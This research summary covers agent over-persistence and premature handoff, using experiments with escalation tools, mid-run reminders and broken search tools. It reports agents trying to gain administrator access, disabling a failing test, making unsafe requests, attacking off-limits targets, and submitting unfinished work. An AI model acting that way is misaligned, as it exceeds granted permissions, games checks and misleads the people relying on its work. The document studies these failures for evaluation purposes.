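In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in files that only the system administrator could change. By step 5 (t*), the system had denied its edit, shown it who owned the files and blocked it from changing their permissions. The agent kept going until it had used all 80 of its steps, retrying the edit, trying to gain administrator access, editing a throwaway copy and disabling the failing test.

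Chen and colleagues define over-persistence as continuing after t* when only outside help can restore progress. The opposite error, premature handoff, is giving up before t* or before retrying a temporary fault.

The experiment ran eight models with two sets of tools. The basic set already let an agent end honestly by reporting that it could not verify its work. The second set added a tool for handing the problem to a person and instructions to use it for persistent faults. The table covers runs on persistent barriers where the agent reached t* under both conditions.

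| Measure | Basic tools | With escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Average step at which evidence was sufficient | 7.51 | 7.52 |
| Average tool calls after that | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Ended by its own choice within ten steps | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Ran until the limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Made an unsafe request afterwards | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The agents found the evidence just as quickly with the new tool but acted on it much sooner. The tool and the instructions were introduced together, so either could be responsible. One possible attractor explanation is that they gave the agents an easier way out of their current course. A simpler explanation is that many agents had treated an unfinished task as unacceptable until they received instructions to the contrary.

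With basic tools, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran until the limit far more often than the other models, and adding the escalation tool cut this by 73 and 65 percentage points, respectively. The two GPT-5.6 models never reached the limit, but the escalation tool still reduced their calls after t* from 10 or 11 to between 2 and 4. The two versions of Qwen3-Coder usually stopped on their own with unverified work, and the escalation tool changed little.

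If anything here is an attractor, it is the goal rather than the plan. In the example, Gemini 3.5 Flash abandoned one method after another and was willing to try methods its operators would not have allowed. Every unsafe request the team detected under a persistent barrier came after t*, but so did most of the agents' calls, because t* came so early. OpenAI saw a similar pattern on hacking problems it chose for their difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked an off-limits target in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

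### Stopping too early, and a reminder to stop

The escalation tool, which makes it easier to leave a failing plan, also caused some premature handoffs. In ten runs with a temporary fault, the agent escalated without changing any code, although the environment would have recovered after two failed calls. GPT-5.6 Terra accounted for nine of the ten, and its success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

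Chen and colleagues then tried sending a message mid-run, which is closer to a correction. Their program monitored the output of Qwen3-Coder-30B for signs of a persistent fault. When it found them, it added a short reminder to review what work was still possible and a draft request for help, both of which the agent could ignore.

| Outcome on a separate set of 102 tasks | No reminder | Reminder |
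|---|---|---|
| Escalated a persistent fault | 16.3% | 42.5% |
| Fixed the bug after the fault was removed | 7.6% | 21.8% |
| Fixed the bug when there had been no fault | 50.3% | 49.0% |

The evidence was already in the record, so the reminder mainly brought it together when the model had to decide. This suggests a failure to connect scattered observations more than a deep basin. But this model seldom ran until the limit even without the reminder. Testing the reminder on Kimi or Haiku, which kept going for dozens of calls, would be more informative, and the test would need reminders of several strengths to measure how the effect changes with dose.

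The point t* marks when the evidence in the record met the team's rules, but an agent that continues after t* may not have recognised that it was stuck.

### Judging a search useless and searching again

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) closed this gap by having the models judge their search results. Seven agents answered questions using a search tool that the team could break so that it returned paragraphs on unrelated topics. After each result, the team asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful. The team did not put the question to the original agent, so it could not affect what that agent did.

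When the tool was broken, the models whose judgments the team recorded rated its results useless 97 to 100% of the time but kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one of 284 questions, although it got 114 of them right when the team forced it to answer at that point.

If useless results push an agent away from searching, a longer run of them should make it more likely to stop. Testing this requires care, because a long run of failures also takes time, and an agent that simply stops late would seem to be responding to them. The team therefore compared different histories at the same step:

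Δ = P(answers, if every result so far was useless) − P(answers, if the latest was useless but an earlier one was useful)

Here P is a probability, and the agent itself judges whether each result is useful. Δ should be positive if useless results build towards a decision to stop, and zero if the decision depends only on elapsed time. In the four open-weight models, Δ ranged from −0.11 to −0.02. It can be negative because an agent with one useful result has more reason to answer. When the team separated the two effects for the three smaller models, each extra useless result still lowered the chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points.

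If useless results act as contrary evidence, a chance of stopping that stays flat as they accumulate counts against both main accounts of persistence. The results stay in the record, so in the attractor account they should push the ball harder as they build up, and in the plain sum they should steadily reduce the total in favour of searching. A flat chance would fit a ball escaping from a fixed valley by noise alone, but then the failures would not be pushing the ball. Each failed search may also give the agent one more example of itself searching, which could cancel the effect of the failure.

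The original prompt mentioned neither the limit of eight actions nor that an unanswered question would count as wrong, so the agents may have seen no harm in searching again. When the team added both facts to the prompt, the smaller models did answer, but mostly with their last action, regardless of what their searches had returned. Doubling the limit moved those answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth and did not improve the models' success when the tool was broken.

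Telling agents to answer after five useless results had at most a partial effect. With a broken tool, every model succeeded more often when software enforced the rule by allowing only an answer. Only Claude Sonnet 5 stopped partly in response to the evidence without being prompted.

Other agents give up too soon. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), a test built from long chains of office and software tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 92.3% of the individual goals in the shortest tasks but 21.3% in the longest, and its failed runs on the longest tasks typically ended with 96% of the allowance unused. A GPT model finished 11 of 81 required pages after using a tenth of its permitted tool calls, then submitted its answer. When the software asked it to confirm, in neutral terms that did not mention the missing pages, it submitted an answer again without doing more work.
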